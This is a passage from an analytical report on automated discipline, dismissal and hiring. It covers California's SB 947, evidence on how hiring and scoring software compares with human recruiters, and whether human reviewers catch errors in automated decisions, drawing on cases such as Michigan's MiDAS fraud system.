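California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on automated discipline and dismissal in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). On 30 September 2026 he signed its successor, SB 947, which applies to public and private employers of any size from 1 July 2027. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state union federation that sponsored SB 947, appealed to "the dignity of work" in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Senator Jerry McNerney's office.

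The law (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026) forbids employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss workers. It covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation for such decisions. Since the law excludes calculators and databases, Ana's employer might argue that it doesn't cover a simple count of scans.

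An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as a supervisor's evaluation, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use the output if that person can't corroborate it or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

The employer must also give the employee a separate plain-language notice when it announces the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output, and it must name a contact. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her data. An earlier version of the bill would have given her a copy of the last 12 months of data, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). A copy might have shown Ana that her scans came from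 the damaged-parcel bench, whereas the description might include only her scans per hour.

The law does not define "primarily", but it places the burden of proof on the employer, which matters because the employer holds the records. Once an official shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system's output or that it followed the rules.

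Enforcement is weaker. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can act against employers, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) lists reinstatement as a possible remedy. Legislators removed a clause that would have let workers sue for damages. Employees can still sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf, but cannot recover lost wages, according to the National Law Review (2026). A proposed federal law would allow up to $20,000 per violation, but has little support.

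Suppose a proper review takes three hours and costs an employer $150. If the penalty for skipping it is $500, skipping saves money on average unless the chance of being caught is above 30%. Legal fees and punitive damages would lower that threshold, but the state would still have to find a substantial share of the violations.

A union contract can waive the law if it does so explicitly and includes its own protections for workers against algorithmic management. The law also exempts some systems that employers need in order to comply with federal rules or contracts on aircraft, defence or space.

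The National Law Review says that the law excludes gig workers. No clause excludes them explicitly, but the law protects only "employees". CalMatters shows that legislators replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed most references to account "deactivation". Since California treats most app-based drivers as independent contractors, the law probably doesn't cover them. That would leave out people like Stephen Normandin, an Amazon Flex delivery driver whose case *Automated Dismissal Decisions, Data Protection and The Law of Unfair Dismissal* (Collins, 2021) takes from press reports on workers "fired by a machine". The EU, by contrast, has banned automated dismissal specifically for platform workers.

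### One dismissal under each rule

Ana's line manager confirmed her dismissal without being able to open her records. The table applies each rule to four versions of her case, which differ in how large a part he played, and assumes that the software counts as an automated decision system in California. It leaves out ordinary employment law, which may require a fair reason for dismissal anyway.

| How the warehouse decides | EU: Article 22 | UK: new rule | California: SB 947 |
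|---|---|---|---|
| The software dismisses Ana by itself | Unlawful unless an exception applies | Usually lawful, with human review if she asks | Unlawful |
| The manager confirms without seeing the records | Probably still "solely" automated, so the same | Probably the same | Unlawful, because nobody corroborated the score |
| The manager checks the scans behind the score, then confirms | Unclear after SCHUFA | Probably outside the rule | Probably lawful, with notice |
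| The manager relies partly on the score and mainly on a record of lateness | Probably outside the rule | Probably outside the rule | Outside the rules on corroboration and notice |

When the manager checks the scans, he finds the same low number that the software reported, because the error comes from the missing code. SB 947 lets him corroborate the score with the data that produced it, so he could follow the law and still confirm a wrongful dismissal. The guidance on Article 22 is stricter, since "all the relevant data" should include where Ana was working.

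In the last version, Ana has the fewest rights, although she may still have lost her job because of the score. She did if the manager would not have dismissed her for lateness alone. Whether he would have dismissed her with a good score is a better test than whether he relied on the score "primarily" or "partly", but he may not know the answer. The US federal principal-basis test has the same problem.

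These rules give Ana a human decision-maker, but none of them clearly requires the manager to speak to her before he decides. He could therefore decide without hearing her excuse, and hearing it is much of what the stronger view asks of him.

### Judgements that no manager can approve

Some rules forbid a use of software altogether, so an employer cannot make it lawful by having a manager confirm the output. Since February 2025, for example, the AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer workers' emotions. A manager may still notice that a worker sounds upset and ask why, so the ban in effect reserves this judgement for people.

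The European Commission's guidelines limit the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice. An EU call centre therefore may not use AI to detect anger in an agent's tone, but the ban probably doesn't cover software that classifies only the words in a transcript.

Adams-Prassl would also ban employers from using data to predict whether workers will exercise their legal rights, such as the right to organise. The 2023 article describes how the supermarket chain Whole Foods gave hundreds of its stores a "risk score" for unionisation. SB 947 forbids employers from using a system to predict that a worker will exercise such rights and then acting against her for it. But a company could close a whole store because of its score without singling anyone out, and the GDPR would not apply either if the data were anonymous.

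### Mercy and favouritism

Letting managers show mercy also lets them favour their friends. Suppose that 20 workers have equally poor records and 10 of them are the manager's friends. Software would dismiss all 20. The manager spares five friends but only one of the other workers. Nobody is worse off than under the software, but the nine others who lose their jobs have a fair complaint, and if the friends share an ethnic background, the manager may have broken discrimination law.

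Bias may also be easier to find in software than in people. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues that investigators with access to a hiring algorithm can change one feature of an applicant and see how the output changes. Nobody can run this test on a manager, who may not know his own motives.

Supporters of human decisions can reply that this is a reason to make managers explain themselves, and that managers can still use software as evidence. The employer could have managers record every excuse they accept, then compare the results between groups. With only 20 cases, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one above about one time in seven, so the employer would have to combine several managers' decisions or look at a longer period. It could also forbid managers to cite poor performance when dismissing someone whose record is good. This would stop them from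 inventing poor performance as a pretext, but still let them spare someone the software would dismiss.

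## Whether the systems decide better than the managers they replace

Supporters of three of the four views need to know whether software decides better than managers, but they mean different things by "better". Employers mainly want staff who work well and stay, courts that enforce discrimination law ask whether a tool treats groups equally, and unions also care about strain and injuries. Supporters of the fourth view don't need to know, because they want a person to decide every dismissal however accurate the software becomes.

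These standards can conflict. Suppose Ana's warehouse raises its target from 180 parcels an hour to 220, and injuries rise from 5 to 6 a year per 100 workers. Output rises by 22% and injuries by 20%, so injuries per parcel fall slightly. The employer could report this as an improvement, even though each worker is more likely to get hurt.

Studies also differ in how well they can show that the software caused a result. A later difference between the groups is probably the software's effect if a lottery decided who got it. But if employers chose where to use it, those workplaces may already have differed from the rest, so the difference may only be an association.

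### A job test that managers could overrule

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for a simple service job similar to data entry or call-centre work. Half the workers left within 99 days, and the firms spent the first weeks training them, so they wanted people who would stay. The firms bought an online questionnaire about applicants' skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on which answers had predicted success in the job. Recruiters saw the rating but could still hire whoever they preferred.

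The firms introduced the test in different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare places that already had it with places that did not. Among nearly 266,000 hires, those hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer. This is fairly good evidence that the test caused the improvement, though assigning the test at random would give better evidence, and firms that buy a test may be the ones with the most to gain from it. The study also compared recruiters who had the test with recruiters who did not, so it does not show how well the test would work without a recruiter.

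To see whether recruiters were right to overrule the test, the researchers counted an exception each time a recruiter hired someone over a better-rated applicant who went without a job. Suppose three green applicants, two yellow and one red compete for two places, and the recruiter hires a green and a yellow. She has made two exceptions, because she passed over two greens for the yellow. The most she could have made is seven, by hiring the red and a yellow, so her exception rate is 2/7, or 29%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

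Recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When the exception rate was one standard deviation (about ten percentage points) above average, hires stayed for about 6% less time. Locations with many exceptions also gained less from the test.

This part of the study measures an association. The data do not include job offers, so a recruiter who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as openings, which makes it less likely that declined offers explain it. The researchers also followed applicants whom a recruiter had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens in this group stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them but only 4% longer than the yellows, and the 4% difference could be chance.

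Recruiters might knowingly accept shorter stays in exchange for faster workers. The researchers had records of output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and these showed no sign that exceptions brought in faster workers. The records also did not clearly show that the test raised output, so the case for the test rests on retention.

Hoffman and colleagues do not conclude that every firm should ban exceptions, since some managers may know something useful that the test misses. The workers in this study did a single task on their own. The recruiters generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had fewer chances to learn from their mistakes than a manager who works with her recruits every day.

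### Software that takes chances on unfamiliar applicants

A model trained on past hires tends to favour applicants who resemble people the company has already hired. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compared such a model with one designed to select some applicants unlike past hires, even though their quality is less certain. The study used applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company. According to MIT Sloan, the company received nearly 90,000 of these applications over 40 months and rejected about 95% of them on the CV alone.

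Both models estimate how likely an applicant is to receive and accept a job offer if interviewed. Suppose two applicants each have an estimated chance of 20%. The estimate is probably within 5 percentage points of the truth for the first, who has a common background, but could be wrong by 15 points for the second, whose background is unusual. The standard model ranks them equally. The exploring model uses the optimistic end of each range, 25% and 35%, and picks the second applicant. Whether or not she gets the job, the result can improve the model's estimates for similar applicants.

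| Who chooses the interviewees | People hired per 100 interviews | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 10 | 9.4% |
| Standard model | 32 | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27 | 24.3% |

At these rates, the company would need 300 interviews to fill 30 posts if its recruiters selected the applicants, 94 if the standard model did and 111 if the exploring model did. An employer that cares only about the number of interviews would choose the standard model, but the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those interviewed would then be less than half what it is under the recruiters. The exploring model would require 17 more interviews than the standard one and select a much more varied group. Both models selected more women than the recruiters did.

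These figures are estimates, because the company never interviewed most of the people the models would have chosen. If the company interviewed 10 of 100 applicants with similar CVs and hired 3, Li and colleagues in effect assume that it would have hired about 30 had it interviewed all 100. The assumption fails if recruiters picked those 10 for some quality missing from the data, but the recruiters had little information beyond the CV.

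The company assigned applicants at random to recruiters, some of whom were stricter than others, and comparing the recruiters' picks supports the estimates. Applicants whom strict recruiters let through did no better at the interview stage than those whom lenient recruiters let through, though they should have if the recruiters could recognise talent in a CV.

The study's weakness is that it mainly measures who got hired, which depends on the company's own interviewers. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which a recruiter at an elite firm said, "Anyone who plays squash I love". If interviewers think like this, a model that predicts their decisions well may be learning preferences unrelated to the job. Performance ratings and promotions for a small group of those hired suggest, but do not establish, that candidates the models scored highly also did better at work.

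Many tests of recruitment software use measures even less closely related to job performance. For example, Zhao and Wei list a nine-day trial in which a search tool raised by 17% the rate at which clicks led to a further step. This doesn't show that anyone hired better staff, though it may be useful to whoever runs the website.

### Interviews by an AI voice agent

Jabarian and Henkel's experiment with voice interviews has the best design of these hiring studies because it assigned applicants by lottery. The recruitment firm received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The main comparison covers the 53,660 that the lottery sent directly to an AI or a human interviewer, according to Zhao and Wei. The other applicants in the lottery could choose between the two.

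Jabarian and Henkel report that 9.73% of applicants in the AI group received an offer, compared with 8.70% in the human group, an increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse on interview quality, offers and retention.

Most of the gain in retention comes from the additional offers. If 12% more people receive an offer and nothing else changes, about 12% more will still be in the job after a month. Among people who accepted an offer, those from the AI group were 6% more likely to start and 6% more likely to stay for a month. This comparison is less reliable, because the lottery made the two groups of applicants comparable, but not necessarily the people in each group who later accepted. But if recruiters had lowered their standards, we would expect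 the people they hired to leave sooner. In the 2026 version of the study, the new hires were also no less productive.

The experiment is too narrow to answer the question in the title of Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article about it from Jabarian's university. The AI conducted interviews, but human recruiters decided on every offer. In the human group, recruiters reviewed their own interviews, while in the AI group they reviewed interviews they had not taken part in, which may have affected their judgment. They gave AI-interviewed applicants higher marks, mainly by rating fewer "low" and more "medium".

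Applicants' reactions were mostly similar in the two groups, although they found the AI less natural. In a survey, 3.30% of those in the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% in the human group. The difference matters for how fair the process feels, but the survey does not establish whether men and women had equal chances of an offer.

When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI, and they scored lower on the language and reasoning tests than those who picked a person. A firm that offered this choice and then compared the two groups might wrongly conclude that the AI interviews had produced weaker candidates. A firm could also make the opposite mistake because, as Aka and colleagues point out, an applicant who completes a long AI interview may simply want the job more than one who gives up.

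The experiment covers one firm and one kind of job, and it measures retention over only a month. Recruiters took about twice as long to review an AI interview as a human one, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, and this offsets some of the time saved. After the study, Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the firm, which had supplied the data but played no part in the analysis. AI may do worse in other kinds of conversation. Jabarian and Henkel cite a study in which AI agents were less effective than people at collecting debts by phone.

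### Scores from language models

The job test and the two CV models learned from what had happened to earlier applicants. A general-purpose language model usually hasn't been trained on such outcomes, so the good results above are weak evidence of how well it would choose applicants.

In January and February 2026, Privacy International tested Talenteria and Manatal, two products that score CVs, and it published the results in July. It posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two of its staff applied to them, each using the same CV every time (Privacy International, *Technical Annex*, 2026).

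Privacy International reports that Talenteria scored ten identical applications for the legal job anywhere from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. Two of them fell below 6, the score under which the researchers had told the software to reject applicants. The software applied this cutoff incorrectly, leaving three of the legal applications unsorted and rejecting only two of the technologist's, although all of the technologist's had scored below 6. Manatal was more consistent, giving eight of the ten technologist applications 28% and the other two a different score. In Talenteria's automated video interviews, the same scripted answers for the legal job scored between 4.9 and 6.0.

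Talenteria (2026) replied that AI scores can vary somewhat, and that qualified human reviewers also sometimes weigh the same CV differently. It has since changed its model and scoring, and now lets recruiters replace the AI's score with their own. Its point about human reviewers is a good one, because Privacy International did not ask any recruiters to score the CVs, and recruiters might have been just as inconsistent. Li and colleagues cite a study in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV.

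An employer could make the comparison itself by hiding copies of the same CV among the applications that different recruiters read. It could also reduce the software's inconsistency by scoring every CV several times and averaging the scores. If a single score is typically off by 0.6 points at random, the average of nine will typically be off by about 0.2 (0.6/√9).

Averaging does not correct a mistake that the software makes every time. When Privacy International added a requirement for one of the United Nations' languages on Manatal, the legal candidate's match rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV mentioned no language qualifications. On Talenteria, a candidate who knew three of the five listed programming languages, and several others, received one star out of four. Talenteria says that employers should use such questions only for strict requirements, such as a work permit. The UK's data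 protection regulator, the ICO, sees consistency as a possible benefit of these tools but warns that their scores "might have limited scientific validity".

The ChatGPT-written CVs outscored the human-written ones on both products, even with unfilled placeholders where the degree should have been. On Talenteria, the best ChatGPT CV scored 3.67 points more than the worst human one, though comparing these extremes exaggerates the usual difference.

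It is unclear why the ChatGPT versions did better. The researchers had pasted the whole job advertisement into the prompt, so the CVs repeated its wording, and the software may have given higher scores for matching words. It may also give higher scores to text that resembles its own output, since Talenteria's screening uses technology from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to add CVs written by a person with the same keywords, and CVs written by other companies' models. If the software does score its own style higher, an applicant could gain an advantage just by guessing which model the employer uses.

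### Whether software treats groups more equally

Findings about bias go out of date quickly. Amazon's model is more than ten years old, and several newer language models show racial bias in the opposite direction from an older one.

To decide whether software is an improvement, we also need to know how well the recruiters it replaces would have done. Li and colleagues cite a large experiment in which recruiters across a range of firms and industries discriminated against black applicants, and another in which hiring managers paid less attention to CVs with Roma-sounding names. Experiments that change only the name on a CV can measure the effect of that name, whether a person or a model reads it. But to rank people against models, we would need both to judge the same applications, rather than compare experiments that used different CVs and jobs.

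Overall equality can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose a tool recommends 300 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, which gives an impact ratio of 1. Half of each group applied for well-paid jobs and half for badly paid ones:

| | Men recommended | Women recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Well-paid jobs | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Badly paid jobs | 100 of 500 (20%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |
| All jobs | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

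An audit of a partly automated public-employment system, reported by Zhao and Wei, examined about 497,000 records of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Overall rates looked equal, but there were disparities by salary, by age and for people who belonged to more than one group, such as older women. For well-paid jobs, the impact ratio was only 0.5. Because people and software both took part in the process, these figures alone cannot show which of them caused the disparities.

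### Performance and productivity at work

There is much less good evidence on software that manages people who already have a job. Supporters sometimes cite studies of how AI raises productivity, but these usually cover workers using AI tools, not workers managed by software. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people used AI, typically to write or code. Productivity rose by about 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. These gains don't show whether software should set a programmer's targets or rate her work. Over 70% of the experiments also used simple, well-defined tasks.

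Some research supports human judgement in reviews of complicated work. Hoffman and colleagues mention one study of a high-skilled service profession in which managers' discretion over performance reviews could be valuable, and another in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals noticed signs of quality that CVs and other numerical measures missed. As they describe them, neither study compared people with a modern AI system, so the findings justify caution about automated ratings but do not prove that managers are better.

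Most managers in the OECD's survey thought algorithmic tools had improved their own decisions, but the survey did not measure how those decisions turned out. Higher measured output can also be misleading, because warehouse workers can raise their recorded rates without shipping more goods.

### Strain and injuries

Most of the evidence on health and working conditions is correlational. In the AIM-WORK survey, Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that conditions were generally worse where employers combined every form of digital monitoring and algorithmic management, and where they used the forms most common in manual work. Conditions did not differ significantly with other forms. Eurofound also found a correlation between performance monitoring and poorer health.

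Such a link can arise even if the software does no harm. Suppose 35% of warehouse workers and 15% of office workers suffer from strain, whether or not software monitors them. If three-quarters of monitored workers are in warehouses and three-quarters of unmonitored workers are in offices, strain will affect 30% of the monitored group and 20% of the unmonitored group, entirely because of the kind of work they do. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people in similar jobs, but employers may still choose to monitor the workplaces already under most pressure.

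The link may also understate the harm, because workers who can't stand the pace may leave before anyone surveys them.

Interviews can show how monitoring might cause strain. Cheon and Erickson describe warehouse workers who had to meet rates they had no part in setting, and who felt that the company treated them as numbers. But workers can also relieve boredom by making a game of beating the system. Cheon and Erickson also cite research in which algorithmic control made women in gig work feel safer. Their study has 16 interviews and no injury rates, so it can't show how often any of this happens, or whether the software makes warehouses more dangerous.

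A higher injury rate at a warehouse with such software would not settle the question either, because the warehouse may also have heavier parcels, newer staff or more robots. A better test would copy the design of the job-test study. A company that introduces new targets one site at a time could record injuries per hour worked at every site before and after each change. If the rate rose at each site soon after the new targets arrived, but not at the sites still waiting, the targets would be the likely cause. The company would have to measure injuries per hour rather than per parcel, for the reason given at the start of this section, and make sure that workers were not afraid to report them.

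### Which tasks favour software and which favour people

The evidence is best for narrow hiring tasks with many similar applicants and results that show up within weeks or months.

| Task | What the evidence favours | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing staff for simple, similar jobs | A validated test as an aid to recruiters, with few exceptions | Probably causal for the test's effect on retention; an association for exceptions |
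| Choosing whom to interview for professional jobs | A trained model, preferably one that explores | Estimates from one company's past applications |
| Conducting a standard first interview | An AI interviewer, with people making the decision | Causal, but from one firm and one kind of job |
| Scoring CVs with a general language model | Neither side yet | Small tests of consistency without human scorers |
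| Judging complicated work | People, tentatively | Studies of human judgement, without a direct contest |
| Setting the pace of work and monitoring it | Neither side; workers' health is a reason for caution | Mostly associations and interviews |

Scheduling software can search far more possible rotas than a manager can, so it should usually find a cheaper one, though not necessarily one that is better for staff.

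Promotion is harder to judge because the poor results at Services Australia may be due to the outsourcing or the separate cut-offs rather than the software.

None of these studies compares software with managers on dismissal decisions. A fair test would be difficult because an employer can't observe how a dismissed worker would have performed if she had stayed. The employer could have software and managers judge the same cases, act on neither judgement, and see which workers improved. This would work only for dismissals that neither the software nor the managers treated as urgent, and it would not measure whether anyone had listened to the workers' explanations.

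## Whether a human reviewer catches the errors

There is no good comparison of software and managers on dismissals, so the usual compromise is to let the software recommend and have a person check. Three of the four views depend on that check. Employers who want to supervise their own systems cite it when they say their tools don't make decisions. Public authorities require it, for example through the AI Act's rules on oversight. People who would reserve dismissals for a human assume that the human will do more than confirm the software's recommendation. Union bargaining doesn't depend on the check, because a union can negotiate a target without anyone reviewing individual cases, though Aloisi and De Stefano want independent human review as well.

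### What a reviewer needs

| A reviewer needs | Otherwise | How an employer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | She reads only the software's summary | Compare the minutes she spends on a case with how long the file takes to read |
| Independent evidence | She sees the same faulty data as the software | Ask whether she can see anything the software did not use, such as the worker's account |
| Competence | She doesn't recognise a wrong output | Give her old cases whose correct answer is known |
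| Authority to disagree | Her objection changes nothing | Count how many of her overrides take effect |
| No penalty for disagreeing | She learns to confirm | See whether overrides count against her own targets |

Ana's line manager may have had most of these, but he could not open the records behind her score. An employer can also record a review that hardly took place. A Dutch appeal court thought Uber's human review of some drivers' deactivations was little more than symbolic.

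A reviewer who has everything in the table may still show automation bias. She may confirm an unjustified warning without checking it enough, or miss a problem because the software did not flag it. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they ignore good advice after seeing software err. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

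### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that better software can make reviewers less careful. In his model, a reviewer checks a recommendation only if the risk of an error justifies the effort. Suppose a recruiter thinks checking is worthwhile only when the software has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. She will check recommendations she considers 80% reliable but not those she considers 95% reliable, so she will miss any errors in the latter. As a result, a recruiter can end up with more mistakes overall when using better software than when using worse software.

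To test this, he hired 181 freelance recruiters, who each assessed 44 applicants for a software engineering job on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an OECD test of adults' skills, so he knew how good each person was at maths. He assigned the recruiters at random to work without AI or with one of three AI tools, and told them how accurate their tool was. After 12 practice applications with feedback, they judged the other 32 for a bonus of up to $20. The table gives his estimates for those 32.

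| Recruiters' help | How often they followed it | Time per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| AI that is right 75% of the time | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| AI that is right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| AI that is almost always right | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

The experiment gives good evidence that recruiters spend less time checking a better tool. It gives only weak evidence that they make worse decisions with one, because the one-point gap between the 75% and 85% tools could easily be due to chance. When Dell'Acqua also accounted for recruiters' confidence in each decision, the gap was borderline statistically significant.

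Recruiters using the 85% accurate tool were right only 74% of the time. For every 100 applications, their overrides introduced about 11 more errors than they corrected. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. He also doubts that the difference in recruiters' accuracy between the two tools would replicate. The instructions called one tool's past performance "very good" and the other's good, so it is unclear whether recruiters reacted to the percentages or the wording.

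More effort might not have helped these recruiters much. In Dell'Acqua's model, a reviewer who makes an effort always finds the right answer, but recruiters without AI were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. A CV gives little evidence of someone's mathematical ability, and the recruiters could not interview anyone or set a test. The experiment is therefore more informative about reviewers who lack independent evidence than about those who have it.

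### Choosing candidates with a biased tool

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied whether people correct a hiring tool's racial bias. They recruited 528 people online, most of whom had little or no experience of hiring. Each participant saw five CVs for a job and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white men and two black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Participants did this once without AI and three times with recommendations that the researchers had written to imitate a neutral, a moderately biased and a severely biased tool.

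For well-paid jobs, participants without AI chose two white candidates and one non-white candidate about half the time, which suggests no preference. Participants favoured white candidates in 75% of cases when a moderately biased tool did so in 74%, and in 90% when the tool always did so. They followed a bias against white candidates just as readily. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by them in some conditions.

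These results are less surprising given the choice participants faced. The four qualified candidates were equally good and only three could go through, so following the tool never meant choosing a worse candidate. Someone who sees a single shortlist also can't tell whether a tool prefers white candidates in general. An employer has to look for this bias across many shortlists, as with other faults that only an analyst at head office would notice.

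Professional recruiters might also have paid more attention. Wilson and colleagues excluded 345 of the 2,300 choices because participants had picked the unqualified candidate, whom the tool never recommended. But participants' hiring experience made no clear difference to how they responded to the tool.

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped by 13% among participants who first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect ideas such as a racial group and high status. It suggests that companies could use the test to reduce bias. The 13% figure is a weak basis for a training programme, because the individual comparisons behind it were not statistically significant.

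### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency provides figures from real decisions. Its software, MiDAS, looked for fraud in benefit claims, including some from as far back as 2007, according to Government Technology. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it decided many cases by itself and referred others to an investigator. The agency later reviewed all the fraud findings from this period that had led to a penalty and that nobody had appealed. The State of Michigan gives these results:

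| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Findings that an investigator had handled were about half as likely to be wrong, but the agency still reversed about 9,900 of them. A widely quoted 93% error rate covers only a first batch of about 22,000 cases that the software decided alone (Associated Press, 2017).

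We can't tell from the figures how many errors the investigators caught, because the figures leave out people whom an investigator cleared before any penalty. Suppose the software sent investigators 1,000 cases, of which 850 were wrong, the same share as among its own findings. If the investigators confirmed all 150 real cases of fraud and 44% of their findings were wrong, they let 118 errors through and caught 732, or 86%. But the software may have sent them stronger cases. If only 500 of the 1,000 were wrong, and investigators again confirmed every real case and had the same 44% error rate, they let 393 errors through and caught 107, or 21%. Investigators could therefore have been very good or quite poor at finding errors. Even in the better case, the software sent them so many wrong cases that nearly half of the findings they confirmed were wrong.

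Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that people lost wages, tax refunds and homes, and that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state refunded $20.8 million and dropped criminal charges against 186 people. In January 2024, a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people.

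The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015, and a new law requires a person to verify each finding. This should prevent the worst results, but a verification requirement alone would still have allowed the 9,900 findings that investigators got wrong.

### Whether oversight rules make matters worse

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such policies can do harm. He compared 41 of them with research on what people can do, and concludes that people mostly cannot perform the oversight the policies expect. A government can still answer criticism of a flawed tool by pointing to the person who checks it, which makes it easier to adopt tools that the government might otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

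Johann Laux, who studies human oversight of AI, says in an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. That trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective. Call-centre agents similarly disliked AI scoring less where a manager could correct the scores, but their reaction doesn't show whether the corrected scores were more accurate.

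Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to approve it. He does not conclude that governments should remove people from decisions. His requirement would have been useful in Michigan, where a trial on a few hundred old cases could have shown how often the software was wrong and how many of its errors investigators caught.

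Human review also affects who takes the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Laux gives the example of a self-driving Uber test car that hit and killed a woman crossing the street in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been streaming a television show, and she took the legal blame. Laux doesn't excuse her, but he asks why the company designed a job so boring that people stop paying attention, and why she could use her phone in the car.

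Ana's manager has a better excuse than the safety driver, who might have braked in time if watching the road. Even a more careful manager would have seen only a red score. If Ana's employer blamed the manager for her dismissal, it would have less reason to look for the missing code.

### When overrides improve results

Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, also says studies consistently find no improvement in performance from human oversight, but he criticises them for drawing general conclusions from highly stylised experiments. Workplaces can differ because staff often know something the software does not.

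In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (2010), van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues studied five supermarkets where software proposed orders and managers could change the proposed orders. Managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quieter ones. The researchers' analysis suggests this improved on the software's plan, which ignored the cost of handling goods in store.

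Warehouse staff can have a similar advantage. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that packers at the Chinese company Alibaba overrode the software's packing instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some did so because they saw a better solution, and others because the instructions were hard to carry out. On average, the overrides slowed packing. The researchers then changed the software to predict when packers would switch to a larger box. In a randomised trial, this cut the packing time for the affected packages by 4.5%. The company benefited by learning from the overrides, even though many were not improvements.

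Whether overrides help can also depend on the product. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) describe an experiment at a car-parts retailer. Letting merchants override the software reduced profitability by nearly 6% overall, but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. The software had less history to learn from for these products, so the merchants' knowledge was more useful.

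In these studies, people improved most on the software's decisions when they had relevant information that it lacked. They also worked with goods, and sales or packing times soon showed whether they had been right. In the study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, recruiters' exceptions to a job test were associated with shorter stays by the people hired. Those recruiters rarely had such feedback. A manager who confirms a dismissal gets even less feedback, because he never sees how the worker would have done.

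### A thousand flags and a hurried reviewer

Suppose software flags 1,000 workers for dismissal and is wrong about 50 of them. A reviewer spends three minutes on each case, or 50 hours in total. She catches 30% of the errors, so 15 people keep their jobs and 35 lose theirs unfairly. She also wrongly clears 2% of the 950 workers who were correctly flagged, or 19 people.

The reviewer slightly increases the total number of mistakes, from 50 with the software alone to 54 (35 + 19). But the two kinds of mistake are not equally serious. An employer that keeps a poor worker can look at her performance again next month, while a worker dismissed by mistake may lose her home. The review prevents 15 wrongful dismissals but leads the employer to wrongly keep 19 other workers. Apart from its cost, it is therefore worthwhile if a wrongful dismissal is at least 1.3 times as bad as wrongly keeping someone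 (19/15).

The table compares her with other reviewers, whose rates are also invented.

| Reviewer | Errors caught | Wrongful dismissals left | Correct flags overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried (catches 30%, wrongly clears 2%) | 15 | 35 | 19 |
| More time, same records (40%, 2%) | 20 | 30 | 19 |
| Hurried but more sceptical (60%, 6%) | 30 | 20 | 57 |
| More time and independent evidence (80%, 1%) | 40 | 10 | about 10 |

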